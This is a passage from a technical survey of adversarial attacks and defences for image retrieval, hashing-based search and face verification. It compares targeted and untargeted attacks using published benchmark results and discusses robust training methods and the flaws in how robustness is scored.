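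An image with a percentile close to 0 can also still rank too low for a user to see it. The test collection holds 10,000 images, so a mean percentile of 1.3 corresponds to about 130th place, which a user who looks at ten results would not reach. These experiments therefore show that an attacker can move a source most of the way to the top, but not how often it would reach the top ten.

On harder datasets, attacks come close to the limit for both goals. Stanford Online Products has about 120,000 photographs of 23,000 products from eBay. In 2020, Zhou and colleagues used a budget of 2.6 on this dataset to raise a source to 0.0 or lower it to 99.7. They suspect that real systems are easier to attack than their small test models, because developers usually train real systems on larger and more difficult data. They also found that models trained with the contrastive loss were more robust than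 those trained with the triplet loss, possibly because the contrastive loss packs each class more tightly.

### Several queries at once

The goals separate clearly when one altered image has to satisfy several queries. These are the 2021 results for Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 77:

| Number of queries | Rank after raising | Rank after lowering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 95.0 |
| 2 | 13.2 | 95.0 |
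| 5 | 20.2 | 95.0 |
| 10 | 22.8 | 95.0 |

For raising, Zhou and colleagues point to geometry and the difficulty of the search, since a source cannot be close to two queries that are far from each other. On a sphere, a point equally close to several mutually perpendicular queries has a cosine similarity to each query of 0.71 for two queries, 0.45 for five and 0.32 for ten. Two random queries from this collection usually show different kinds of clothing. A source placed between them is closer to each query than unrelated images are, but images from that query's own class still outrank it. Each class fills a tenth of the list, so the source should rank near the 10th percentile, and the measured figure is 13.2.

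The lowering queries don't conflict in this way, because they all come from the 100 images closest to the source. Most of those presumably belong to the same class of about 1,000 images, so a position far from one of them is far from all of them. Zhou and colleagues say that extra queries hardly matter because the queries are correlated, so part of the contrast in the table comes from how they chose the queries. Raising an image's rank for ten queries that all showed similar shirts would probably be only slightly harder than raising it for one.

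Lowering an image's rank may still be geometrically easier than raising it when the queries are spread out. The point furthest from ten perpendicular queries has a cosine of −0.32 with each. If unrelated images have cosines near 0, this point ranks last for all ten queries, whereas the point closest to all ten still ranks behind images from each query's class. Neither paper tests this directly by lowering a source's rank for random queries.

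Extra queries can also constrain the untargeted goal if they differ from each other and the budget is tight. The product photographs offer a partial test of this. Each product has only about five photographs in a large collection, so the closest 1% are almost all of other products, and the lowering queries there should be less alike. At a budget of 2, lowering weakened from 55.7 with one query to 41.2 with ten, but at a budget of 8 it fell only from 99.3 to 97.9.

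### Altering the query

In a query attack, the attacker alters the search image, for instance by intercepting it before it reaches a shopping site, to raise or lower chosen candidates in the results. The losses are the same as before, except that δ is added to the query q. Perturbing the query changes its distance to every image in the collection, so the attack can also disrupt the other results. A search for a lamp might return shelves and toasters, which would make the manipulation obvious.

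Zhou and colleagues therefore added a second loss term that keeps the five best of the original results near the top. The term's weight sets how strictly it protects these results. The table gives their 2020 results on handwritten digits (MNIST) with one chosen candidate.

| Weight of protection | Candidate after raising (from 50) | Protected results | Candidate after lowering (from 0.5) | Protected results |
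|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 94.1 | 89.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 55.5 | 35.6 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 37.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Without protection, the lowering attack moves the query away from everything it used to match, so the five best results fall almost as far as the chosen candidate. With a protection weight of 100, the attack still raises a candidate most of the way to the top but lowers one by only 8 points. The candidate to be lowered starts in the top 1%, close to the images that have to stay in place, so a query that stays near those images also stays near the candidate. This made lowering one item without moving its neighbours much harder in this experiment than raising a random item.

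When the rest of the results may change freely, the attack weakens as the number of candidates grows, just as the candidate attack weakened with more queries. Raising one candidate brought it to 0.2, while raising ten brought them only to 29.6 on average. Lowering was less affected, going from 94.1 for one candidate to 92.3 for ten.

A further experiment in the 2020 paper tested whether a single fixed pattern could work on any image of a digit. On images not used to find it, such a pattern raised candidates from rank 50 to 18.5, but lowered them only from 0.7 to 9.4. Altering each image separately moved candidates to 2.1 and 93.9 respectively on the same model. A shared pattern thus kept about two thirds of the effect for the targeted goal and about a tenth for the untargeted one. One possible reason is that images moved towards the same query can all use similar features, while the best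 way out of a dense neighbourhood differs from image to image.

### Moving away, moving to a target, moving to the nearest error

The 2021 paper also tests attacks with simpler objectives on the query's embedding. An embedding-shift attack maximises the distance between the altered query and the original, regardless of where the query ends up. Zhou and colleagues note that this is the same as the untargeted attack by Bai and colleagues, and that an earlier attack on retrieval by compressed codes has the same goal. A targeted mismatch attack maximises the cosine similarity between the query and a randomly chosen target image. Greedy top-1 misranking reduces the distance between the query and the closest image of a wrong class. Its goal is untargeted, even though it aims at a particular image, because any wrong first result counts as a success.

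The table shows the results on undefended models. Recall@1 is the percentage of queries for which the first result belongs to the right class. The budget is 77 for the two collections of small grayscale images and 8 for the photographs.

| Images | Recall@1 before attack | Embedding shift: distance moved (at most 2) | Embedding shift: Recall@1 | Targeted mismatch: cosine with target | Greedy top-1: Recall@1 |
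|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.0 | 1.31 | 0.6 | 0.94 | 10.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.6 | 1.53 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 6.7 |
| CUB (birds) | 53.9 | 1.76 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 14.1 |
| Cars | 62.5 | 1.82 | 0.0 | 0.87 | 13.4 |
| Online products | 62.9 | 1.69 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 6.3 |

On the bird photographs, a distance of 1.76 means that the average altered query has a cosine of about −0.55 with its original. The targeted attack reaches a cosine of 0.88 with a random target at the same budget. If this model verified pairs with a threshold between those two values, both attacks would succeed on the average query. So with full access and no defence, the targeted attacker is at little disadvantage on these models. However, the averages do not show how well the attack works on the hardest targets, and a cosine of 0.88 does not guarantee that the target comes first in the results.

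Greedy top-1 misranking leaves more correct first results than embedding shift does, even though it targets the error that looks easiest to cause. Croce and Hein's attack on classifiers benefited from targeting wrong classes, but it could try nine of them, whereas greedy misranking targets only one image. Its objective also does not reward increasing the distance between the query and correct images. If the query stops slightly short of the wrong image, a correct one nearby may still be closer. This is fairly likely on the bird photographs, where almost half of the unaltered queries return the wrong species. Another attack in the same tests both pulls wrong images closer and pushes correct ones away, and it reduced Recall@1 to 0.0 on all three collections of photographs.

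### Pushing and pulling in person re-identification

Bai and colleagues tested untargeted and targeted attacks on person re-identification, the search for one pedestrian across several cameras, by altering images in the collection. Their untargeted attack increased the average distance between a query and its true matches from 0.80 to 1.42, and the true matches dropped down the list. They note that no one can predict which images will then rank highest, or which other person's query an altered image will resemble. The targeted attack filled many of the top places with altered images of the wrong people, and in one example a search with a photograph of a woman returned men.

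They measured the untargeted attack on two full datasets, but illustrated the targeted attack with example result lists and gave no success rate. They also found that an attacker who knows the network benefits from also knowing how the system measures distance. Images altered to defeat Euclidean distance did less damage when the system ranked by a learned distance, and vice versa.

Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether pushing an image away from its own identity works better than pulling it towards another. They call the reference photograph a guide. For a guide g and another photograph p of the same person, the triangle inequality gives

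d(x + δ, p) ≥ d(x + δ, g) − d(g, p)

If the attack pushes the source to a distance of 1.4 from the guide, and p lies 0.3 from the guide, the source must be at least 1.1 away from p. Pushing the source away from a single guide therefore moves it away from all similar photographs of that person. If the attack instead pulls the source towards a stranger's photograph h, the lower bound on its distance from p is d(h, p) − d(x + δ, h), which is large only if h is far from p and the source gets close to h.

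The experiments fit both bounds. Pulling towards a random person was always weaker than pushing. Pulling towards the most distant person in the available images was stronger than pushing only at budgets of 5 and above, where the source can move far enough to benefit. Combining pulling and pushing worked best. On one model, Bouniot and colleagues reduced mean average precision from 76.0 to 0.5 with the combined attack and to 3.2 by pushing with a single guide. An attack that pushed a noisy copy of the source away from the original, and so needed no other photographs, reduced it to 2.3.

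An older attack pulls the source image's embedding towards the point opposite its original position. It reduced precision only to 43.7 on that model, and it had almost no effect (77.5 to 75.7) when the system ranked by cosine similarity. A likely cause is that the gradient is zero at an unaltered image. Pushing from a noisy copy avoids this and reduced precision to 0.3 under the same conditions.

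All of these scores measure how completely the system fails to retrieve the right person, even when the attack pulls towards someone else. Greedy misranking pulls towards the nearest wrong image because it needs only one error at the top, but ruining the whole ranking calls for a distant wrong image. A successful pull doesn't always ruin the ranking. Bouniot and colleagues cite an earlier attack that made a system retrieve images of a chosen wrong class but lowered its mean average precision only slightly.

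### Robust training and the goal it blocks

Adversarial training creates altered images while the model is learning and trains the model to handle them. For ranking models, the obvious version alters each triplet to maximize its loss. This tends to make the model collapse, giving all images nearly the same embedding. Zhou and colleagues avoided this in 2020 by training on images altered so that their embeddings moved as far as possible from their original positions. Raising an image's rank and lowering it require moving an embedding in different directions, but both require a large movement, so a model that limits movement should resist both attacks. They later named the method embedding-shifted triplet training.

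Zhou and colleagues describe two weaknesses of the method in the 2021 paper. An embedding pushed in an arbitrary direction can land in another class, and training then moves it the wrong way. The alteration can also turn a difficult triplet into an easy one, from which the model learns nothing. Leaving the anchor unaltered reduces the first problem, and this change alone improved their overall robustness score on the bird photographs from 5.3 to 26.6.

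The replacement, anti-collapse triplet training, alters the positive and the negative so that their embeddings come together, then trains the model to separate them. When the embeddings coincide, they are equally far from the anchor, so the triplet loss equals the margin. The attack cannot make the triplet any harder than that, which makes collapse unlikely.

The first method trains against movement in any direction, while the second trains against a pull between two particular images. Their results on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 77 reflect this difference. The third row shows a variant whose loss includes a direct penalty for movement.

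| Training | Recall@1 before attack | Distance moved by embedding shift | Recall@1 after embedding shift | Cosine with a random target | Rank after raising | Rank after lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 1.53 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 95.0 |
| Embedding-shifted | 78.6 | 0.38 | 57.2 | 0.96 | 12.1 | 32.7 |
| Movement penalty | 71.2 | 0.02 | 51.4 | 0.96 | 38.0 | 17.8 |
| Anti-collapse | 79.4 | 0.45 | 58.5 | 0.22 | 34.7 | 11.3 |

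Embedding-shifted and anti-collapse training protect about equally well against embedding shift, but only anti-collapse training helps against targeted mismatch. The training goal does not fully explain this difference, because embedding-shifted training also brought the cosine down to 0.23 when the margin was 0.8 instead of 0.2.

With the movement penalty, an attacker can move a query's embedding by only about 0.02, yet the average query ends up with a cosine of 0.96 with a random target, a distance of about 0.27. On average, the two images must therefore have been within 0.29 of each other before the attack. Zhou and colleagues suspected that reducing movement can shrink the embedding space, and these figures support that.

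The shrinking of distances matters less for ranking, which depends only on relative distances, and this model resists attacks that raise an image's rank better than any other in the table. In a system with a fixed threshold, the shrinking would make images of different people match without any attack. An operator would have to set a new threshold before anyone could tell which attack goal the training had blocked.

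### The Empirical Robustness Score

Zhou and colleagues compare defences using an Empirical Robustness Score that combines ten measurements. Each runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better for the defender. For both candidate and query attacks, they double the rank after raising, which starts at 50, and take 100 minus the rank after lowering. They convert the distance moved and the cosine with a random target to the same scale. Three more measurements are Recall@1 after embedding shift, after greedy misranking and after the attack that pushes and pulls at once. The tenth is the share of queries whose original first result stays in the top four when an attacker tries to remove it.

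Only three of the ten measurements (candidate raising, query raising and targeted mismatch) measure whether the attacker brings a chosen item closer. The other seven measure movement, lost results or lowered ranks, so the overall score mostly reflects untargeted attacks. Averaging the published measurements separately for each group shows differences that the overall score obscures.

The table includes a later defence from Zhou and Patel's *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, which defines a triplet's hardness as d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative). Their method, hardness manipulation, raises the hardness during training up to a set limit that increases as the model improves. An optional loss term also preserves the order of images within a class.

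| Images and training | Recall@1 before attack | Three targeted measurements | Seven other measurements | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, none | 53.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Birds, embedding-shifted | 8.5 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Birds, anti-collapse | 27.5 | 38.0 | 32.2 | 33.9 |
| Birds, hardness manipulation | 36.5 | 36.1 | 35.8 | 35.9 |
| Birds, hardness manipulation with extra term | 34.9 | 29.6 | 38.7 | 36.0 |
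| Products, none | 62.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Products, embedding-shifted | 46.0 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.7 |
| Products, anti-collapse | 47.5 | 56.1 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| Products, hardness manipulation | 47.7 | 59.0 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Products, hardness manipulation with extra term | 46.8 | 56.9 | 63.6 | 61.6 |

On the bird photographs, hardness manipulation has a higher overall score than anti-collapse training but resists targeted attacks slightly less well. The extra term barely changes the overall score but lowers the targeted average by 6.5 points. The drop comes from targeted mismatch, where the cosine rises from 0.52 to 0.75. Resistance to both kinds of raising improves slightly. Zhou and Patel attribute the higher cosine to a tendency towards collapse, so here too the training draws all images closer together.

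The results of the candidate attacks alone suggest that robust training blocks lowering a source more than raising one. After anti-collapse training on the bird photographs, an attacker with a budget of 8 could still raise a source from 50 to 15.5, more than two thirds of the way to the top, but could lower one only to 37.7. On the product photographs, the attacker could raise a source to 24.1 and lower one to 10.5. The uneven spacing of images complicates this comparison, as it did for undefended models, because a source in the middle of the list can overtake many others by moving slightly.

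Robust training can keep images from falling to the bottom of the list and still leave the first few results easy to displace. In a strict test of the untargeted goal on the bird photographs, the original first result stayed in the top four for only 1.0% of queries after anti-collapse training and 2.9% after hardness manipulation. On the product photographs, the figures were 15.3% and 44.3%.

Another flaw of the overall score is that a collapsed model can score well. In one experiment, Zhou and Patel set the hardness too high and the model collapsed. Its Recall@1 of 0.8 made it useless for retrieval, but its overall score was 29.7, not far below the 33.9 of anti-collapse training. An embedding that never moves gets the maximum score on the distance measurement, and the ranks in a collapsed model mean little, which raises its score on other measurements.

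### The cost of a defence, and newer work

Robust training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Anti-collapse training nearly halved Recall@1 on the bird photographs, from 53.9 to 27.5, but lowered it by only 0.4 points on handwritten digits. With hardness manipulation, Recall@1 was 36.5 on the birds and fell only from 62.5 to 62.3 on car photographs. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that much of hardness manipulation's advantage comes from how they chose triplets for training. Anti-collapse training with the same choice of triplets reached 39.4 on the birds, but its overall robustness score fell to 24.2.

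A defence can also look far stronger than it is if the test images were altered to fool a different model. Bai and colleagues trained a pedestrian model on altered images and reported a mean average precision of 74.1 under attack, compared with 0.4 for the undefended model. But they had computed the altered test images on the undefended model. When Bouniot and colleagues rebuilt the defence and attacked the defended model, mean average precision fell from 70.1 to 2.6 with a similar attack and to 0.6 with their strongest one.

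The original defence used a frozen copy of the model to generate altered training images. Bouniot and colleagues instead generated new ones throughout training, using both pushing and pulling guides. Their defended model's precision was 16.8 under the strongest attack and 69.9 without an attack. They did not test whether an attacker could still make the defended model return a chosen person.

Later work has concentrated on collapse. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Collapse-Oriented Adversarial Training with Triplet Decoupling for Robust Image Retrieval*, argue that altering all three images of a triplet at once moves each only slightly, so the attack used in training is weak. Their method alternates between altering the anchor and altering the other two images. It also monitors for collapse, giving most weight to images close to the anchor. If signs of collapse appear, it reverses the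 alterations so that they help the model instead of attacking it. Across three datasets and ten robustness measurements, the method improved on earlier defences by 7% on average with half as many attack steps. Tian and colleagues also consider the Empirical Robustness Score unfair and propose a replacement.

Researchers have also recently examined whether these defences suit the way people use embeddings. Some applications group unlabelled images into clusters instead of comparing a new image with fixed, stored ones. Ke (2025) points out in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* that an attacker may then alter both images in a pair, which makes either goal easier. The earlier defences that Ke examined need labelled reference images during training, which clustering lacks. Ke instead trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, so that one altered image is less likely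 to fool them all, and reports much better robustness than with defences adapted from classifiers.

Most of this research uses small models. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reviews the defences for ranking models and notes that they use networks no larger than ResNet-18, a small standard image network, and lose about 15 to 26 points of Recall@1 on the bird and product photographs. None of these defences starts from a strong pretrained retrieval model or sets a limit on the accuracy lost. Larger models trained on images and text may behave differently. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), a robustly trained model of this kind still returned sensible neighbours after an embedding-shift attack, though this attack tests only the untargeted goal.

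## Full-access experiments on hash-code retrieval

Large image-search systems often store a short binary code for each image instead of a full embedding, because binary codes are small and quick to compare. Deep hashing trains a neural network to produce these codes. The network computes K numbers for each image, where K is usually between 12 and 64, and the signs of these numbers form a K-bit code. The system then ranks images by Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two codes differ. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the cosine similarity of two codes is 1 − 2 × distance / K, so two 32-bit codes that differ in 8 bits have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

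The attacks on continuous embeddings moved an image towards one query or one photograph. Targeted attacks on hashing usually aim instead to make an altered query return images with a chosen label. No single code represents a label, so the attacker must first choose a target code.

### Pushing a code away from its original

*Adversarial Examples for Hamming Space Search* (2020) introduced an untargeted attack called HAG (hash adversary generation), which alters a query so that its nearest neighbours have nothing to do with its content. *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (2023) sets its objective beside the targeted one. With h for the code of an image, D for Hamming distance and hₜ for the code that represents the target class:

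untargeted: maximise D( h(x + δ), h(x) )

targeted: minimise D( h(x + δ), hₜ )

Both attacks are subject to the budget ε, and both move the image towards a particular code. For HAG, this is the complement of the original code, in which every bit is flipped, because any bit that differs from the original matches the complement. The attacker can compute the complement from the source image, and the attack can succeed long before every bit has flipped. A targeted attacker has to flip the bits that differ from hₜ and keep the others unchanged. For two unrelated 32-bit codes, that means flipping about 16 bits and keeping the other 16.

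The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its gradient can't guide the search. Attackers replace it with tanh(α × output), a smooth curve from −1 to 1, and increase α during the search. For an output of 3, the slope of this curve is 0.01 when α is 1 but 0.09 when α is 0.1, so a small α lets the search adjust bits that are far from flipping.

### A majority vote for the target class

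The simplest aim point is the code of one randomly chosen image from the target class. If that image is unusual for its class, the altered query will land among the wrong neighbours. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, proposed an attack called DHTA, which uses a set of n images from the class and minimises the average distance to all their codes:

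average distance = (1/n) × Σ D( h(x + δ), hᵢ )

They find the best code for this objective, the anchor code, by a majority vote on each bit. For example, if three images have the codes 110010, 100011 and 110111, the vote gives 110011, which differs from each of them in one bit, for a total distance of 3. Aiming at any of the three original codes instead gives a total of 0 + 2 + 2 = 4.

The vote minimises the total because each bit contributes to it separately. A bit's contribution is the number of codes that have a different value at that position, which is smallest when the bit takes the majority value. In the example, the minorities are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 3. This proof concerns only codes, so it does not guarantee that some image within the perturbation budget has the anchor code. It also does not consider where other classes lie.

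Bai, Chen and colleagues tested the attack on two image collections and two video collections, with codes of 16 to 64 bits and a perturbation limit of 0.032 on normalised data, or about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale if pixels run from 0 to 1. They measured success by targeted mean average precision (t-MAP), which is high when images with the target label rank near the top. On 100 classes from ImageNet with 32-bit codes, unaltered queries had a t-MAP of 1.4. Aiming at one random image raised it to 58.3, and aiming at an anchor code from nine images raised it to 77.8. Unaltered queries retrieved their own class with a mean average precision (MAP) of 62.7, so the anchor-code queries retrieved the target class better than genuine images typically retrieved their own. This is probably because the anchor code lies near the middle of the class, while the codes of genuine images are scattered around it.

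Three images were enough for the attack to score higher than genuine queries at every code length tested. The attack weakened when the target was a class the hashing model had never seen in training, and t-MAP fell to 54.1 with nine images and 32 bits. The codes of an unseen class are probably more scattered, so no single code represents it well.

### Taking other classes into account

An anchor code can be close to its own class and still be close to another. *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with ProS-GAN, which trains a small network to turn a label into a prototype code that is close to the codes of images with that label and far from the codes of other images. A second network, the generator, produces the altered image from the source image and the target label in a single pass. A third network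 scores how real the result looks, which pushes the generator towards natural-looking images.

Later work showed that no training is needed to find such a code. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval*, calculate what they call a mainstay code directly:

code = sign( Σ wᵢ × codes with the label − Σ wⱼ × codes without it )

The weights w keep the larger group from dominating. A vote still decides each bit, but an image from another class now counts as a vote for the opposite of its own bit value. In the earlier example, the sixth bit was 1 by two votes to one. If every image from other classes also has a 1 there, that bit doesn't distinguish the class, and the formula changes it to 0.

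*Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives nearly the same formula for an untargeted attack. Its pharos code represents the source image's own content, and the attack moves the image as far from that code as possible. HAG instead moves away from the code of a single image, which may be unusual for its class. A poorly chosen reference code can therefore weaken an untargeted attack too.

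### Separating poor aim from poor reach

A targeted attack can fall short because its aim code represents the class badly or because the altered image never reaches that code. Wang, Zhang and colleagues make it possible to separate these causes by also searching with the aim codes themselves, as if an image had reached them exactly. They tested codes of 12 to 48 bits on three photo collections in which an image can have several labels. The table gives t-MAP over all retrieved images for 32 bits.

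| Images | Unaltered query | One random image | DHTA | Anchor code itself | ProS-GAN | Prototype code itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K (38 labels) | 63.5 | 84.7 | 88.4 | 88.7 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| NUS-WIDE (21 labels) | 55.7 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 81.3 |
| MS-COCO (80 labels) | 42.7 | 59.9 | 63.2 | 64.4 | 71.7 | 71.9 |

DHTA scores 0.3 to 2.8 points below its own anchor code, and the anchor code scores 2.9 to 7.5 points below the prototype code. On all three collections, the choice of code therefore caused a larger loss than the search for an image with that code, though the two losses are almost equal on NUS-WIDE.

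ProS-GAN may also have an advantage because it only penalises large changes and has no fixed limit, whereas DHTA had a budget of 8. On FLICKR-25K, ProS-GAN's typical (root-mean-square) change was 5.7 brightness levels, compared with 2.1 for DHTA. This does not seem to explain ProS-GAN's lead, because a version of DHTA with a coarser search changed pixels by 6.3 levels and still scored only 88.7, the same as its anchor code.

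The learned codes are less dependable than these results suggest. When Yuan and colleagues re-ran ProS-GAN on MS-COCO with a different hashing model, its t-MAP was 33.3, below the 52.7 from an attack that targeted one random image. The prototype code itself scored 36.2, so the problem was the target code. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the method's sensitivity to its settings and to the difficulty of learning one code for images with many labels.

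Their own experiment comes closest to a matched comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks. They ran both against the same type of hashing model, with the same formula for the aim code, 100 search steps and a budget of 8. They measured the untargeted attack by MAP for the true label, where a lower value means a stronger attack. They computed both the targeted and untargeted measures on the top 5,000 results, and the figures below are for 32-bit hash codes.

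| Images | MAP before attack | Targeted attack: t-MAP | Its aim code: t-MAP | Untargeted attack: MAP | Its aim code: MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | 82.3 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| NUS-WIDE | 77.5 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 11.9 | 11.8 |
| MS-COCO | 57.4 | 58.0 | 60.1 | 11.2 | 11.1 |

On the first two collections, both attacks do as well as if they had reached their aim codes exactly. On MS-COCO, which has the most labels, the targeted attack falls short by 2.1 points, and by up to 3.4 at other code lengths, while the untargeted attack is never more than 0.2 away. The attack that aims at the code of a single random image scores 52.7 on MS-COCO, almost the same as that code's 52.9, so nearly all of its shortfall from the mainstay code's 60.1 comes from the choice of code.

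These codes may be easy to reach because a 32-bit code sets 32 conditions, each on the sign of one number, while the attacker can adjust about 150,000 pixel values. Since these results are averages over random labels, some targets could still be much harder to reach.

### Both goals on the untargeted measure

A high t-MAP can't be compared directly with a low MAP, so several studies measure how much a targeted attack harms retrieval of the true class. On ImageNet, Bai, Chen and colleagues found that DHTA reduced MAP at least as much as HAG did at three of four code lengths. With 64 bits, DHTA reduced it from 70.1 to 1.7 and HAG reduced it to 2.3. On short videos of human actions, however, HAG was more effective, reducing MAP to between 3.3 and 3.6, compared with 6.6 to 7.6 for DHTA. They tested 100 queries per collection, so small differences mean little.

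Wang, Bai and colleagues made the same comparison on the three collections with several labels per image, using codes of 16 to 64 bits and a budget of 8. They also attacked models defended by ATRDH, a form of adversarial training built on a targeted attack. These are the MAP scores for 32 bits, where lower again means more damage:

| Images and model | No attack | One random image | DHTA | HAG | Away from pharos code |
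|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K, undefended | 81.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 | 24.4 | 15.2 |
| NUS-WIDE, undefended | 76.7 | 31.8 | 26.0 | 14.3 | 11.5 |
| MS-COCO, undefended | 57.9 | 21.8 | 19.2 | 13.6 | 9.4 |
| FLICKR-25K, defended | 73.3 | 54.6 | 53.3 | 45.6 | 33.8 |
| NUS-WIDE, defended | 65.9 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 47.5 | 42.2 |
| MS-COCO, defended | 50.9 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 27.5 | 21.4 |

On the undefended models, replacing one random image with the majority vote closes 31% to 55% of the gap between the targeted attack and HAG. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how success is measured. A photograph labelled "person" and "water" counts as a correct result for either label, so an altered query can retrieve its target class perfectly and still return images that share a label with the source. Such overlaps are common in these collections, as shown by the high t-MAP of unaltered queries (43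 to 63 in the tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues). On ImageNet, where the unaltered t-MAP was about 1, the gap almost disappeared. With overlapping labels, as with a match threshold, a targeted attack can succeed without also succeeding as an untargeted one.

The gap between the attacks remains when they all run for the same number of steps. The pharos attack normally takes 100 steps and DHTA 2,000. When Wang, Bai and colleagues gave every gradient attack 20 steps, MAP on NUS-WIDE fell to 26.9 under DHTA, 15.4 under HAG and 12.4 under the pharos attack.

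A better aim point helps much less on the defended models, where the vote closes only 2% to 28% of the gap to HAG. On NUS-WIDE, DHTA lowers MAP by 9 points, while the pharos attack lowers it by 24. When a model resists large movements, it is harder to reach a code chosen without regard to the source, but an untargeted attack can still use whichever bits flip most easily. ATRDH may also resist targeted attacks better because it was trained on them.

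Yuan and colleagues found that their adversarial training weakened both targeted and untargeted attacks on NUS-WIDE. The targeted attack's t-MAP fell from 74.0 to 39.4 with 32-bit codes. Averaged over code lengths, MAP under their untargeted attack rose from 12 to about 50, compared with 61 without an attack. On FLICKR-25K, t-MAP fell only from 88.9 to 76.5.

### Aiming with a description

*DiffHash* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) specifies the target with text instead of a label. A language model that accepts images writes five short descriptions of a target image, and a small network learns to turn them into a code close to the one the hashing model gives that image. The attack then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It converts the source image into the generator's compressed representation, adjusts that representation until the image's code approaches the one from the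 text, and converts the result back into an image. In one test, removing the small network reduced t-MAP from 82.1 to 22.2.

Liu and colleagues used the same three photograph collections, with codes of 16, 32 and 64 bits, and measured t-MAP on the top 5,000 results. With 32-bit codes, DiffHash scored 80.0 on NUS-WIDE, 62.7 on FLICKR-25K and 59.4 on MS-COCO, while DHTA scored 36.1, 52.4 and 29.5. They did not compare DiffHash with an untargeted attack. The stated budget is 8, but the published algorithm has no step that brings pixels back within a limit.

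The low scores for DHTA make this comparison hard to trust as a full-access result. On NUS-WIDE, DHTA scored 85.7 in its original paper and 70.9 when Yuan and colleagues re-ran it. CSQ, the hashing method that Liu and colleagues attacked, does not explain the difference by itself, because Wang, Bai and colleagues used DHTA on a CSQ model with a different network and reduced its MAP from 80.1 to 27.4. In a further test on another hashing method, DHTA's altered queries had a lower t-MAP than unaltered ones (54.2 against 62.0), which should not happen when a working attack has access to the model's gradients.

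### When the hashing model is not the one attacked

Precise targeting matters much less in a transfer attack. In *You See What I Want You to See*, Xiao and Wang attacked ImageNet models that return only images within 5 bits of the query's code. Targeted attacks almost always succeeded with full access, but fewer than 1% transferred to another network, compared with about 10% for ordinary classifiers. Most failed images had codes far from every class, so they retrieved nothing. Only about 0.006% of 32-bit codes lie within 5 bits of a given code, so much of the code space is far from any class.

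In tests on NUS-WIDE by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, changing only the code length did little to weaken a transferred attack. DHTA images computed on a 12-bit model had a t-MAP of 70.4 on a 32-bit model with the same network design, close to the 71.9 for a direct attack. When the two models had different designs, DHTA raised t-MAP only from 55.5 to 56.0, while ProS-GAN raised it to 64.4. ProS-GAN's larger pixel changes may explain part of that advantage.

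Huang and Shen (2025), in *HUANG*, compared several attacks with a budget of 8 in what they describe as a black-box setting. For 32-bit codes on MS-COCO, t-MAP was 35.6 for unaltered queries, 39.5 for DHTA, 45.7 for the mainstay code and 55.9 for their own attack, which also uses a diffusion model. However, their attack learns its aim code from codes that the attacked model produces, which a pure transfer attacker would not have. DiffHash also reported strong transfer, with a t-MAP of 61 to 67 on five other networks, compared with 11 to 12 for DHTA and 7 to 9 for unaltered queries.

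## Verification systems: benchmarks and physical trials of both goals

Raising the match threshold τ in a face verification test makes dodging easier and impersonation harder, so which attack looks harder depends partly on τ.

### Setting a threshold from a false-match rate

An operator first decides how often the system may wrongly accept a stranger, for example once in a thousand comparisons. The operator then computes similarity scores for many pairs of different people and sets the threshold τ so that only the tolerated share of scores lies above it. The number of pairs limits the precision of τ. Most face studies use Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of 13,233 photographs with a standard list of 3,000 different-person pairs. At a tolerated rate of 0.1%, only three of those pairs would score above τ. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and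 Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, instead calibrated on the entire collection, which contains about 88 million possible pairs, almost all of different people.

The false-match rate measures how often unaltered photographs match by accident, and it does not limit what an attacker can achieve. It affects an attack only through the threshold τ, which is set higher when fewer false matches are tolerated.

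A physical trial shows how much the choice of τ can matter. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) had ten people wear printed stickers on their foreheads in front of a camera. The attackers had full access to ArcFace, a widely used face model. Each participant tried to stop matching their own photograph and to match another participant. On average, similarity to their own photograph fell from 0.92 without a sticker to 0.31, and similarity to the target rose from 0.09 to 0.30. Zheng and colleagues reported similarities instead of success rates so that the results would not depend on a threshold. The table gives the number of participants whose average similarity would have met each goal at three thresholds.

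| Threshold τ | Dodging succeeds | Impersonation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.30 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.45 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

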